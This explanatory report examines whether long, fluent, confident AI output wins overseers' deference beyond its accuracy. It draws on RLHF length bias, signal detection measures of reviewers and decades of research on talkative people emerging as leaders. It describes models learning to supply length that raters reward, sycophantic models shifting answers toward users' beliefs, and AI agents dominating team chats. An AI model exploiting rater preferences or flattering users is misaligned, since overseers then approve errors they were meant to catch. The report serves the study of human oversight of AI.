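# Do fluent, verbose AI systems gain unearned authority over their human overseers?

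## What unearned authority is and how to detect it

Unearned authority is the deference people give an AI system's output because it is long, smoothly written or confident in tone, beyond what those features reveal about whether it is correct. Psychologists have studied the same features in people for decades and found that members of groups that start without a leader tend to treat whoever talks most or sounds surest as the leader. This matters for AI because organisations now ask employees to check and approve text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can produce long, grammatical, confident text on almost any topic at almost no cost. If reviewers respond to it as group members respond to a talkative colleague, they will let through errors they were asked to catch.

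A Canadian case illustrates the reviewer's position. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report on a shortage of nurses and doctors that the consulting firm Deloitte prepared for a provincial government. The report cited several fake studies attributed to real researchers. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) describes a similar accusation against another consulting firm, over as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

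An official who has to sign off on such a document would need a day to read it and a week to look up every reference. The official knows health policy but not the research on why nurses quit, and every page looks competent, with firm conclusions and correctly formatted references. Lawyers have been in the same position. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which attorneys submitted fictitious court decisions that an AI system had generated, and a federal court sanctioned them. None of these episodes proves that polish caused the lapse. Haste would also explain them, which is one reason unearned authority needs a testable definition.

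### Overseers, deference and training

In this report, an overseer is a person who must judge, approve or correct an AI system's output, such as a rater who compares answers for a developer, a programmer who reviews generated code, or a doctor who signs a generated letter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's output and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight ranges from taking over when the system fails to the most demanding form, in which person and system together outperform either alone. Error detection falls between these and matters most here. According to Gaube and colleagues, it depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and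 whether the available interventions work. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a good deal of regulation depends on overseers being able to detect errors.

Deference means accepting an output, or moving one's judgement towards it, because of who or what produced it or how it is presented. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of when deference is reasonable. On this account, a source has epistemic authority for someone who can rationally judge that it will reach a more accurate conclusion than they would alone. On a stricter version, the authority's word replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Patients often defer to doctors in this way, usually with good reason.

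In a conceptual argument, not an experiment, Lack and colleagues accept that an AI system can hold such authority for a limited task. A researcher may use one to summarise articles the researcher has already chosen, on the understanding that the system does not verify them or look for missing ones, and that the summary still needs checking against the originals. The strict version puts an overseer in an odd position, though, because the authority's word would replace the independent weighing that the overseer is there to supply.

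Some overseers also help to make the systems. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

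1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean an even chance. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores record what raters preferred, which coincides with what is true only as far as the raters could tell. If raters like an answer better for being long, the reward model learns to score length, and the language model learns to supply it. A preference for longer outputs that remains when quality is equal goes by the name of length bias.

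### The test for "unearned"

A cue is something an overseer can observe and use to guess at something hidden, in this case whether an output is correct. Length is the number of words in the output. Verbosity is using more words than the content needs, so a long answer isn't necessarily verbose. Fluent prose is grammatical, well organised and smooth, while processing fluency is the reader's feeling that something is easy to take in. Fluent prose tends to produce that feeling, but so can a familiar phrase or a clear typeface.

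Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, explain judgements about AI systems with psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model". Each cue has a relevance, meaning how closely it correlates with the hidden quality being judged, and a utilisation, meaning how heavily the judge weighs it. An accurate judge weighs each cue according to its relevance. The paper gives human-like design as an example of a mismatch, because it can raise people's trust but a developer can add it to a system of any quality.

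The test for unearned authority applies the same comparison to acceptance. For an assured tone as against a hedged one, it is

excess = [P(accept | assured) − P(accept | hedged)] − [P(correct | assured) − P(correct | hedged)].

Suppose overseers approve 85% of assured answers and 65% of hedged ones, a gap of 20 points. If 78% of the assured answers and 70% of the hedged ones are correct, the difference in accuracy justifies 8 points of that gap, and the other 12 are unearned. If the approval gap were smaller than the accuracy gap, overseers would be giving tone too little weight.

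This subtraction can mislead when the decision is yes or no. An overseer who approves only answers that seem at least 80% likely to be correct will switch from no to yes when a cue raises their estimate from 79% to 81%. Acceptance then jumps although correctness has barely changed, and the overseer has made no mistake. Experiments avoid this problem if they ask people how likely an answer is to be correct.

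Experiments can also mislead, because researchers usually hold the content fixed and vary a presentation cue such as length. The cue is then irrelevant within the study, so any rise in acceptance counts as excess. This shows that people respond to the cue, but not that they would be wrong to do so at work, where a system's longer answers may really be better. The cue's relevance has to be judged from the system's ordinary output, and it may vary by model or task.

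Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use signalling theory to explain why a cue would lose its relevance. In that theory, a signal stays reliable when it is hard to fake. A good record in outside audits, for example, takes time and effort to build. Well-made prose also used to take hours of work and usually some knowledge of the subject. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "fluency trap" for what happens when generating text takes almost no effort but readers still treat fluent text as though it had taken a lot. Appeals to authority take just as little effort. In 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations, Biswas and Lin found language invoking research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9%, and a written web address in 1.33%. That gap is very wide, although they detected the language by matching word patterns, which is a rough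 method, and a link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim.

### Measuring what an overseer does

Suppose an overseer has approved or rejected a batch of outputs and someone has established which of them were correct. The hit rate H is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepted. The false acceptance rate F is the share of incorrect outputs that the overseer accepted. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing these decisions with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart from how ready the person is to say yes. The formulas are

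d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination. It is zero for an overseer who accepts incorrect outputs as often as correct ones. The second, c, measures response bias, and it is negative for someone inclined to accept and positive for someone inclined to reject. Some papers count a caught error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ as it is.

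In an invented example, an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct. One reviewer sees short versions of them, and a comparable reviewer sees long versions with the same content.

| | Short versions | Long versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 84 | 85 |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 55% |
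| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Response bias, c | −0.51 | −0.89 |

With the long versions, the reviewer accepts 11 wrong outputs instead of 8, because the reviewer's response bias has shifted toward accepting any output, right or wrong. A manager who tracked only right decisions would miss this and conclude that the long versions had helped a little, and d′ would not reveal the problem either. Acceptance rose from 80 outputs to 87 while the number of correct outputs stayed at 80, so by the test above, all seven points are unearned.

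Whether the change does harm overall depends on the stakes. The long versions lead reviewers to approve four more correct outputs and three more incorrect ones, so they are worse whenever a wrong approval does more than four-thirds as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is easily true for a drug dose but perhaps not for an advertising slogan. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A test that scores only the errors caught rewards reflexive suspicion, because a reviewer who rejected every output would get full marks. With only 20 incorrect outputs, a difference of three could also easily be luck.

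Real reviewers can show the same pattern. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and others with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions. But compared with people who worked alone, c was 0.19 lower among those who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also received an explanation. The study shows a shift in the threshold for saying "yes" that accuracy and d′ did not reveal. It doesn't show that anyone deferred to a long answer, because "yes" meant that the theme was present, not that the AI was right.

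People can also lean towards rejecting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which AI systems gave labels or probabilities without any prose. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, meaning that people only weakly distinguished right advice from wrong and were markedly reluctant to take any. Fluent text would have to overcome that reluctance before it could do any harm.

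A yes or no hides how sure the overseer was. If overseers state a probability for each output instead, two other measures become available, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both. AUC, the area under the curve, measures discrimination: it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The researcher sorts the N judgements into M bins by confidence and computes

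ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of judgements in bin m, conf(Bₘ) their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) the share of those outputs that were correct. Take someone who gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 35 are correct, and 60% to another 50, of which 30 are correct. The first group is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the error is 0.10. The formula ignores direction, so one has to look at the bins to see whether the overseer was overconfident.

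Neither calibration error nor AUC can replace the other. An overseer who rated each of the 100 outputs in the table 80% likely to be correct would have a calibration error of zero, but an AUC of 0.5, because the ratings would not separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers without improving their discrimination, which is the pattern unearned authority would produce.

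### Other reasons for approving a wrong output

The concept closest to unearned authority is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In automation bias, people defer to a signal because a machine produced it, so even a warning light with no text can trigger it. To isolate unearned authority, an experimenter keeps the machine the same and changes only how its output reads.

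A sycophantic model defers to the user by shifting its answer towards what they already believe, so the user approves an error that was partly their own. Unearned authority, where the overseer defers to the model, is easiest to see when the output contradicts the overseer's view and the overseer gives in.

Persuasion is broader than unearned authority, since arguments, evidence and past performance can all change a mind for good reasons. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human advisers and reports that a helpful track record made the AI advisers more persuasive but not the human ones. A track record is evidence of reliability, so influence that rests on it can be earned, even if the next piece of advice is false. The study detected no relation between the length of a conversation and the adviser's success, but it measured length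 in messages, so this result offers little evidence about the length of a single answer.

Trust is an attitude, and it is justified when it matches how trustworthy the system is. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls justified trust "warranted" and unjustified trust "unwarranted". An overseer with warranted trust in a system that is right 95% of the time will still approve some wrong outputs, so a single bad approval, even a famous one, doesn't show that the system has unearned authority.

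Overload is the hardest to tell apart from authority, because length can cause both. An overloaded reviewer approves page 140 because there are 60 more to go, and may not think the document is any better for being long. Schlicker and colleagues point out that behaviour that looks like trust may reflect time pressure. If extra time or a smaller batch brings acceptance back down, the problem was overload. If acceptance stays high even when the reviewer has ample time, and the reviewer also rates the long version as more likely to be correct, that points to authority.

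The signal detection measures can partly separate overload from authority. Overload should mainly reduce d′, since the reviewer never reaches the errors, while authority should mainly lower c. But a tired reviewer may also approve by default, which lowers c, and an impressed one may stop looking for errors, which lowers d′. The two are still worth separating because they need different remedies. More time or less text fixes overload, but shortening a document may not help a reviewer who believes it because it sounds expert.

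### The argument in four premises

The worry about fluent, verbose AI systems combines research on human groups with facts about how developers train language models. It has four premises.

1. Among people, talking a lot and sounding confident win influence regardless of the quality of what the speaker says.
2. The same cues win influence when the speaker is a language model.
3. In language models these cues are poor guides to correctness.
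4. The resulting deference lets errors through review.

The first premise draws on two lines of work in psychology. Research on leader emergence concerns whom a group names or treats as its leader when none was assigned, and research on the confidence heuristic concerns people's habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The second premise extends the first by analogy, and the analogy could fail because a talkative person takes up time that others might have used and contradicting that person has social consequences, whereas a reader can skim a chatbot's answer or close the window.

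The third premise rests on a claim about incentives, which *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) states well. People who speak fluently and confidently lose reputation over time if events prove them wrong, which keeps fluency and confidence roughly reliable as cues. Training a model towards what readers prefer produces the fluency and confidence without that penalty. However, raters also prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, and a model may write more when it has more to report, so the cues could keep some of their value, though how much would have to be measured.

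The first premise could be false and the conclusion still true, because researchers can test the second directly by showing people AI text. The human research gives a reason to expect an effect and some idea of how it might work. If the third premise fails, overseers who defer to length and confidence are using good evidence, and their deference is earned. If only the fourth fails, overseers are impressed but the errors are still caught, perhaps by a compiler or a second reader. The last three premises also have to hold for the same people doing the same work, so students' belief in long answers to trivia questions is weak evidence about a programmer who can run the code.

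## Talking time and leadership in human groups

The babble hypothesis is the idea that the amount people say in a group, regardless of its quality, determines whether others come to see them as leaders. If that were literally true, leaders' authority would be entirely unearned, because people would follow the biggest talker whatever the talk revealed about that person's knowledge. The evidence favours a milder version, in which the amount of talk has its own effect but good ideas also count. Psychologists took decades to reach even this conclusion because talkative people also tend to differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how much they know and how much they want to be in charge.

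The research began with Bass (1949), *An Analysis of the Leaderless Group Discussion*, which studied groups discussing a problem without an appointed chair. The time each person spent talking correlated about 0.9 with that person's leadership ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations that high are rare in psychology, and they sometimes mean that two measures record nearly the same thing. People rating who led a discussion among strangers may have little to go on except how much each person talked.

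Later studies point in the same direction. *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange* describes 176 groups of three, each of which elected a leader within a four-minute session. Leaders spoke for longer than followers, by about 0.63 standard deviations. *Follow the Leader* (2022) finds a similar pattern in writing. It examines open-source software projects, where programmers deal with one another largely through text, and reports that the amount a developer wrote was strongly associated with becoming a leader. The size of the estimate is hard to believe. Each 1% increase in text went with a 95% increase in the chance of becoming a leader at a given time, so 10% more text would multiply that chance about 800 times. The direction of the association is more credible, but the paper identifies leadership with coordination work, and coordinating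 people online largely means writing to them, so some of the text may have been part of the work of leading.

None of these figures shows that talk causes leadership. People may talk a lot because the group already treats them as its leader, or because they know the answer and explaining it takes time. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to control how much someone talks or who knows what.

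### Changing who talks and who knows

Riecken (1958), in *The Effect of Talkativeness on Ability to Influence Group Solutions of Problems*, controlled which group member had useful information. Groups first held ordinary discussions, which showed who talked most and who talked least. Riecken then privately gave one of those two people a hint towards a good solution to a further problem. The solution was adopted by 11 of 16 groups when the most talkative member had the hint, and by 5 of 16 when the quietest member had it.

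Groups were therefore much less likely to accept the same useful idea when a quiet person offered it. With so few groups, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Riecken also didn't control how much people talked, so the natural talkers may have explained the hint better, or repeated it when the others ignored it the first time. The study is still unusually relevant to oversight because it recorded whether groups accepted a specific idea, not just whom they admired.

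In *Experiments on the Alteration of Group Structure*, Bavelas and colleagues (1965) manipulated who talked in group discussions. Each participant sat in front of lights that the others could not see. The experimenters picked someone who had said little in an earlier discussion and used the lights to encourage that person to speak, while discouraging the others. The quiet member talked more, and the rest of the group then rated that person higher as a leader. This is better evidence that talking more causes higher leadership ratings, since the experimenters, not the group, decided who would talk. But the extra talking may not fully explain the higher ratings. The lights also signaled to a hesitant person that their contributions were welcome, which probably made them sound surer, and reduced competition from the other members.

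Neither experiment rules out the possibility that talkative people become leaders because they say useful things. Jaffee and Lucas (1969), in *Effects of Rates of Talking and Correctness of Decisions on Leader Choice*, addressed this by planting a confederate, an assistant who poses as an ordinary participant, and controlling both how much the confederate said and whether the confederate's decisions were correct. Groups chose the talkative confederate as leader even when the confederate was never correct. Regula and Julian (1973), in *The Impact of Quality and Frequency of Task Contributions on Perceived Ability*, similarly found that how often a person contributed affected how much influence the others credited them with, but the quality of the contributions did not.

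A confederate who is always wrong and still gets chosen is a clear example of unearned authority. However, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, object that many experiments on talking time restricted how participants could communicate, how much reliable information they could get, or both. People who can't tell which answers are right can't hold wrong ones against the speaker. Choosing the talker may then be a reasonable guess, since people who have a lot to say about a problem sometimes do know more about it outside the laboratory, and participants aren't told that the experimenter has removed that connection.

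### Where quality counts

In other experiments, groups also took quality into account. Gintner and Lindskold (1975), in *Rate of Participation and Expertise as Factors Influencing Leader Choice*, varied how much a confederate participated and how expert they seemed. Both affected the choice of leader, which contradicts the literal version of the babble hypothesis.

Sorrentino and Boutillier (1975) found a more mixed result in *The Effect of Quantity and Quality of Verbal Interaction on Ratings of Leadership Ability*. Their confederate talked a lot or a little, and made good or poor contributions. Quantity mattered more than quality for ratings of leadership ability, as the hypothesis predicts, but quality affected how competent the other members thought the confederate was. People can let a colleague lead without believing what the colleague says, and an overseer's task is closer to judging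 competence than to choosing a leader.

The kind of group may matter too. *Communication and emergent group leadership* reanalyses discussions among strangers doing an exercise and among members of standing groups whose task had real consequences for them. What people said seemed to affect perceived leadership, beyond how much they said, only in the standing groups. The paper suggests that content counts when the task is real. But the standing groups also had a shared history, so their members had had time to learn whose contributions were unreliable. Either explanation would make laboratory groups of strangers a poor model of an office, where the reviewer knows the author and may have to answer for mistakes.

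Group members' actual influence can also differ from their perceived influence. *Expertise and Air Time as Bases of Actual and Perceived Influence in Problem-Solving Groups* (Bottger, 1984) measured both. One can measure actual influence by collecting everyone's own answer before the discussion and checking whose answer the group's final decision most resembles. Perceived influence is what the members report. Bottger found that air time correlated with perceived influence, while expertise correlated with actual influence. If groups generally work this way, babble does little damage, because the experts still shape the decision even when the credit goes to those who talk most.

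*An Input-Process-Output Analysis of Influence and Performance in Problem-Solving Groups* (Littlepage et al., 1995) linked talking to actual influence as well. Riecken's findings also suggest this link, since the groups were more willing to adopt a solution when a talkative member proposed it. The disagreement matters here because the harm comes when an overseer's judgement changes, not when the overseer merely thinks a chatbot impressive.

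### Estimating the effect of a second of speech

MacLaren and colleagues tried to measure the effect of talk in groups that could communicate freely. They observed 256 students playing computer strategy games in 33 groups, which averaged nearly eight people each. One randomly chosen "operator" in each group worked the controls. The researchers measured how long each person spoke and counted the votes each received when participants named the people they had seen as leaders.

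Comparing votes with speaking time directly would repeat the problem with Bass's correlation. If a group takes to someone in the first few minutes and keeps asking that person what to do, the person talks more because they are already leading. Statisticians would call speaking time "endogenous" here, meaning that it is correlated with unmeasured causes of the outcome. One solution is to find an instrument, which is something that changes how much people talk but can't affect their votes in any other way. The operator role is a natural candidate. It is assigned at random, so operators should be no wiser or more charming than anyone else on average, but they have to talk to the others about what to do next.

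The method, two-stage least squares, runs two regressions. Leaving out the other control variables, they are

talk = π₀ + π₁ × operator + π₂ × personality + u

votes = β₀ + β₁ × predicted talk + e,

where u and e stand for everything the equations leave out. The first regression predicts how many seconds each person will speak from the operator role and personality scores. The second relates votes to those predicted seconds instead of the seconds the person actually spoke. If a group's admiration drew an extra minute of talk out of someone, that minute isn't in the prediction, so it can't inflate the result. The coefficient β₁ is the number of extra votes that an extra second of speech brings.

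The calculation is simplest with the operator role as the only instrument. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators speak for 100 seconds longer than other members and receive three more votes. If talk is the only reason for the extra votes, each extra second adds 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03 votes.

MacLaren and colleagues estimated 0.031 votes per second of speaking time, or about one vote for every 32 seconds. This can only describe fairly small differences in speaking time, because at that rate a speaker in a group of eight would win all seven other votes in less than four minutes. In *Speaking Time and Leadership*, a plain-language account of the research, MacLaren (2021) adds that speaking time was far more strongly associated with leader emergence than tests of cognitive ability or personality were. MacLaren writes that the people who emerged as leaders spoke the most but were not necessarily the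 most qualified.

The reliability of the estimate depends first on how well the instruments predict talking time. The usual check is the F statistic from the first regression, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. Here it was about 5.5. Weak instruments pull the two-stage estimate back towards the ordinary regression estimate it was meant to improve on. By a standard approximation, 1 ÷ (F + 1) of the original bias remains, or about 15% here. That bias is not severe, but weak instruments also tend to make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

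A second difficulty is more serious because no statistic can settle it. Personality appears in the first equation but not the second, which assumes that personality affects votes only through talk. This is hard to believe, since an outgoing person may also win people over by smiling, and a bossy one by pointing at the screen. The operator role has the same problem despite being randomly assigned, because the person using the mouse may look like the leader even when silent. In the invented example, if sitting at the controls were worth one vote by itself, talk would account for only two of the three extra votes, and the true effect would be 0.02 votes per second, a third less than the estimate.

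MacLaren and colleagues also fitted alternative models, and they report that speaking time kept its direct effect when they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. This makes it less likely that the effect of talking merely reflects intelligence or extraversion. But each alternative has a weakness. Letting personality affect votes directly removes the doubtful assumption that it doesn't, but leaves fewer variables for predicting speaking time. An ordinary regression needs no instruments, but it can't rule out that leadership caused the talking. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the estimate of 32 seconds.

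It is also unclear whether speaking time itself matters or only accompanies more important behaviour. MacLaren raised this question in an interview for PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), naming interruptions, posture and changes of pitch as candidates. MacLaren also acknowledged that researchers may not yet have found a good way to measure the content of speech. A poor measure would make the quality of speech seem less important than it is, and the quantity more important.

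### A second test on recorded calls

Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with a different task in *Signaling with babble?* (2025). According to *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an account from one researcher's university, LSU, 198 students in 38 teams took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest over Zoom. Each member had information the others lacked, such as weather forecasts or details of a climber's health, so everyone had a reason to speak. The researchers measured each person's share of the talking from the recordings, and asked members to say who had led and how much each of the others had spoken.

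People who spoke more received higher leadership ratings. Their teammates were good at noticing who was talking, and how much talking they noticed from a person correlated with how they rated that person. This matters because a cue can hardly influence people who don't perceive it. The study could not establish whether speaking steadily or in bursts makes a difference.

The two studies reached different results on gender. Loignon and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women after accounting for speaking time. MacLaren found that men received higher ratings than women even after accounting for men's tendency to speak more, and that the gap was widest among those who received the most votes in their group. Loignon's study is newer, but with 38 teams it could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't refute MacLaren's result.

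Center for Creative Leadership's *Chatterboxes in Charge* (2025), by two of the same researchers, explains that these supposedly leaderless teams each had a formal leader, chosen at random, who decided when to move on to the next stage. The leaders had no special information and no power to reward or punish anyone, yet they spoke 2.5 times as much as ordinary team members and four times as much as members with the role of observer. Because the role was assigned at random, personality can't explain the gap. But some of the biggest talkers carried the title of leader, and their teammates may have rated them highly for that reason.

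### Why talk might make a leader

Loignon and colleagues explain the effect with signalling theory, discussed earlier in connection with well-made prose. Group members can't see who would make a good leader, so they rely on speaking time, which they can observe. It is an open question whether speaking time deserves that trust. According to LSU's account, it is associated with measures of intelligence but may be a better indication of dominance. Talking does at least take a human some effort, and the speaker risks saying something foolish in front of colleagues.

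Expectation states theory, a sociological account of how status forms in groups, offers another explanation. Members guess who will be good at the task from what they can observe, including characteristics such as age or gender that may be irrelevant. They then ask the people they favour for their opinions and receive those opinions more warmly, which encourages those people to say more. On this view, how much people talk is partly a result of status they had before the discussion. The theory would predict a preference for men that persists after allowing for speaking time, like the one MacLaren reported.

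Groups may also let whoever they think is in charge talk more. The Center for Creative Leadership's researchers suspect that being the leader encourages a person to talk and encourages everyone else to let them, and the behavior of their randomly chosen leaders is consistent with this. Ambition could also lead candidates to talk more. In the 176 groups that elected a leader, the winners reported a much greater wish to lead than the others did, so some of their extra talking may have been an attempt to win the role.

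The lights in Bavelas's experiment changed people's ratings, which suggests that talking more can lead others to see someone as a leader. Status also seems to increase talk, since even a meaningless title made people much more talkative. The most likely explanation is that the two reinforce each other, so a little early talk or status brings more of both.

Whether the effect carries over to written text depends largely on why talkers become leaders. If they do so mainly by taking speaking time from rivals, length should matter much less in text, because a long document doesn't take anyone's turn. If people treat quantity as a sign of knowledge or effort, the effect could persist. The open-source projects suggest that it might, but writing in those projects was so close to the work of leading that they can't show whether it does.

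### Being seen as a leader and leading well

Following talkative people would do no harm if they led well, and a little evidence suggests that they sometimes do. In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* (Rennie, Prieur and Platt, 2023), 16 members of a student club solved problems on video calls, in groups of four that changed each round. The problems were "hidden profile" tasks, in which each person holds some clues that the others lack and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. After each round, everyone named a leader.

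Share of talking time predicted these choices better than anything else, including the person's rank in the club. An extra ten percentage points of talking time roughly doubled the estimated odds of receiving a vote. The amount of relevant information a person contributed was not a useful predictor once the model included the other factors, which suggests that people won votes by talking more, whatever they said. But the people who emerged as leaders also focused more on the correct option than the club's senior members did. Members also shared the talking less equally in the ten sessions that ended with the right answer than in the other six.

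So a dominant talker may have helped these groups. But the unequal talking may instead have been a result of success, since a member who has worked out the answer will spend time explaining it. Either way, the finding is fragile because there were only 16 sessions, with the same 16 people rotating through them.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested leaders' effectiveness on a much larger scale. They assigned 249 people to lead and gave each of them six different, randomly chosen groups of three human followers. Each group worked with its leader on hidden-profile problems by text chat. The researchers predicted how well each group would do from everyone's individual skills, then looked for leaders whose groups kept beating the prediction. Because the followers changed each time, a leader could not look good merely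 by having clever teammates.

The leader made a large difference. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems correctly, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Both figures are averages over these groups and similar ones in which AI agents took the followers' places. The number of words leaders wrote was not associated with how well they led. The better leaders asked more questions, and their groups took turns more in conversation. This makes sense for a task in which the followers hold clues that the leader needs, since the leader has to let them speak to learn those clues.

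The analysis of word counts was exploratory, and the researchers didn't vary how much anyone wrote, so it doesn't prove that talking more is useless. The task also rewards drawing information out of people, and leaders who have to give orders in an emergency might need different habits. The followers didn't choose their leaders, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred the wordy ones. Combined with the research on leader emergence, though, it suggests that how much people say predicts who will become leader much better than it predicts who will lead well.

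Weidmann and colleagues also asked participants how much they wanted to lead such a team in future. More overconfident participants were more willing to lead, with a correlation of 0.27. Yet leaders who judged their own performance more accurately tended to contribute more to their teams, with a correlation of 0.21. Both correlations are modest, but they suggest that a group led by whoever volunteers will tend to have a somewhat overconfident leader.

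## Whether a talkative AI comes to lead a group

People who talk a lot in a group tend to gain influence, but the reasons may not apply to a language model. For a person, talking takes effort, leaves others less time to speak and can be an attempt to gain status. None of this is true of a chatbot's text. In experiments with groups of humans and AI agents, the agents do influence people, but they seem to do so mainly by agreeing with one another or by taking over part of the work. There is little evidence that writing more increases their influence.

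### How an AI speaker differs from a human one

A model can produce ten pages about as easily as one. Once readers learn this, they should stop treating length as a sign of knowledge, which would weaken the effect. Until then, the extra text could make the effect stronger, because readers still caught in the "fluency trap" described earlier will keep responding to length.

If people who talk a lot gain influence partly by taking up limited speaking time, a wordy AI should gain less influence in a text chat, where everyone can type at once. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) supports this for groups with junior and senior members, where adding an AI agent made no significant difference to how many messages people sent. Speech may be different. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI communicated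 more often and for longer than its human teammates, and teams with an AI communicated less overall than all-human teams. But the humans may have had less to say to a machine, so this doesn't prove that the AI kept them from speaking.

A model also has no rank to win and no way to punish anyone, which should weaken what psychologists call normative conformity, or going along with others to avoid their disapproval. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral choices, a participant who had faced human opinions mentioned fear of judgement, while one who had faced an AI's asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Informational conformity, or going along with others because they probably know better, doesn't depend on that fear. It might even be stronger with an AI, since people are unlikely to suspect a chatbot of seeking promotion.

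People may give less weight to text they know a machine wrote. In the pooled data described earlier, people were markedly reluctant to take advice from AI, which should weaken the effect wherever readers recognise a model's work. That reluctance disappears when a consultant pastes the same text into a report under the firm's name.

Finally, an overseer has formal authority to reject a model's output, whereas nobody in a leaderless group can settle a dispute. This authority should weaken the model's influence, but it doesn't help an overseer who believes a wrong answer. Many overseers also work alone, without a colleague who might object, and that could strengthen the model's influence.

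On balance, these differences suggest that an AI will gain less influence by talking a lot than a person would. But they mostly reduce social pressure, and an overseer can approve a wrong answer without feeling pressured.

### Teams with a wordy AI member

*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes of text chat to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing. The AI's messages were about three times as long as the students', despite instructions to keep its replies short. It sent at least as many messages as each student did, so it must have written at least around three-fifths of its team's words.

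The AI also sounded like a leader. Software that counts words by category scored its language 76 for expressing leadership or status, against 47 for its human teammates. It used "we" and similar words more than twice as often as they did, a habit that Weidmann and colleagues found among effective leaders. But on a measure of how much each member's messages drew replies from the others, the AI scored 0.10 and its human teammates 0.09, a difference well within chance.

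That measure could easily miss deference. It compares the meanings of messages, so a student who accepts the AI's proposal by typing "ok" probably adds little to the AI's score. Choi and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that this happened. The AI often proposed how to sort the items, named the essentials and asked for agreement, and the students often briefly agreed. But the researchers did not report who the students thought had led, or whose ranking each team's answer most resembled, so the study can't show whether talking so much gave the AI any influence.

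No published experiment appears to have varied an AI member's share of the talk and then measured its influence or leadership ratings, as Bavelas's experiment with the lights did for people. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) used a robot limited to gestures and simple utterances, and left open whether a robot that took its own speaking turns would affect a discussion more directly. *ProACT* (2026) warns that people may treat an agent's interventions as authoritative, but it tested models on fixed conversation histories, so nobody could defer to the agent. A direct test would have one agent make the same suggestions in long or short versions, assigned at random, and count how often groups adopted each version.

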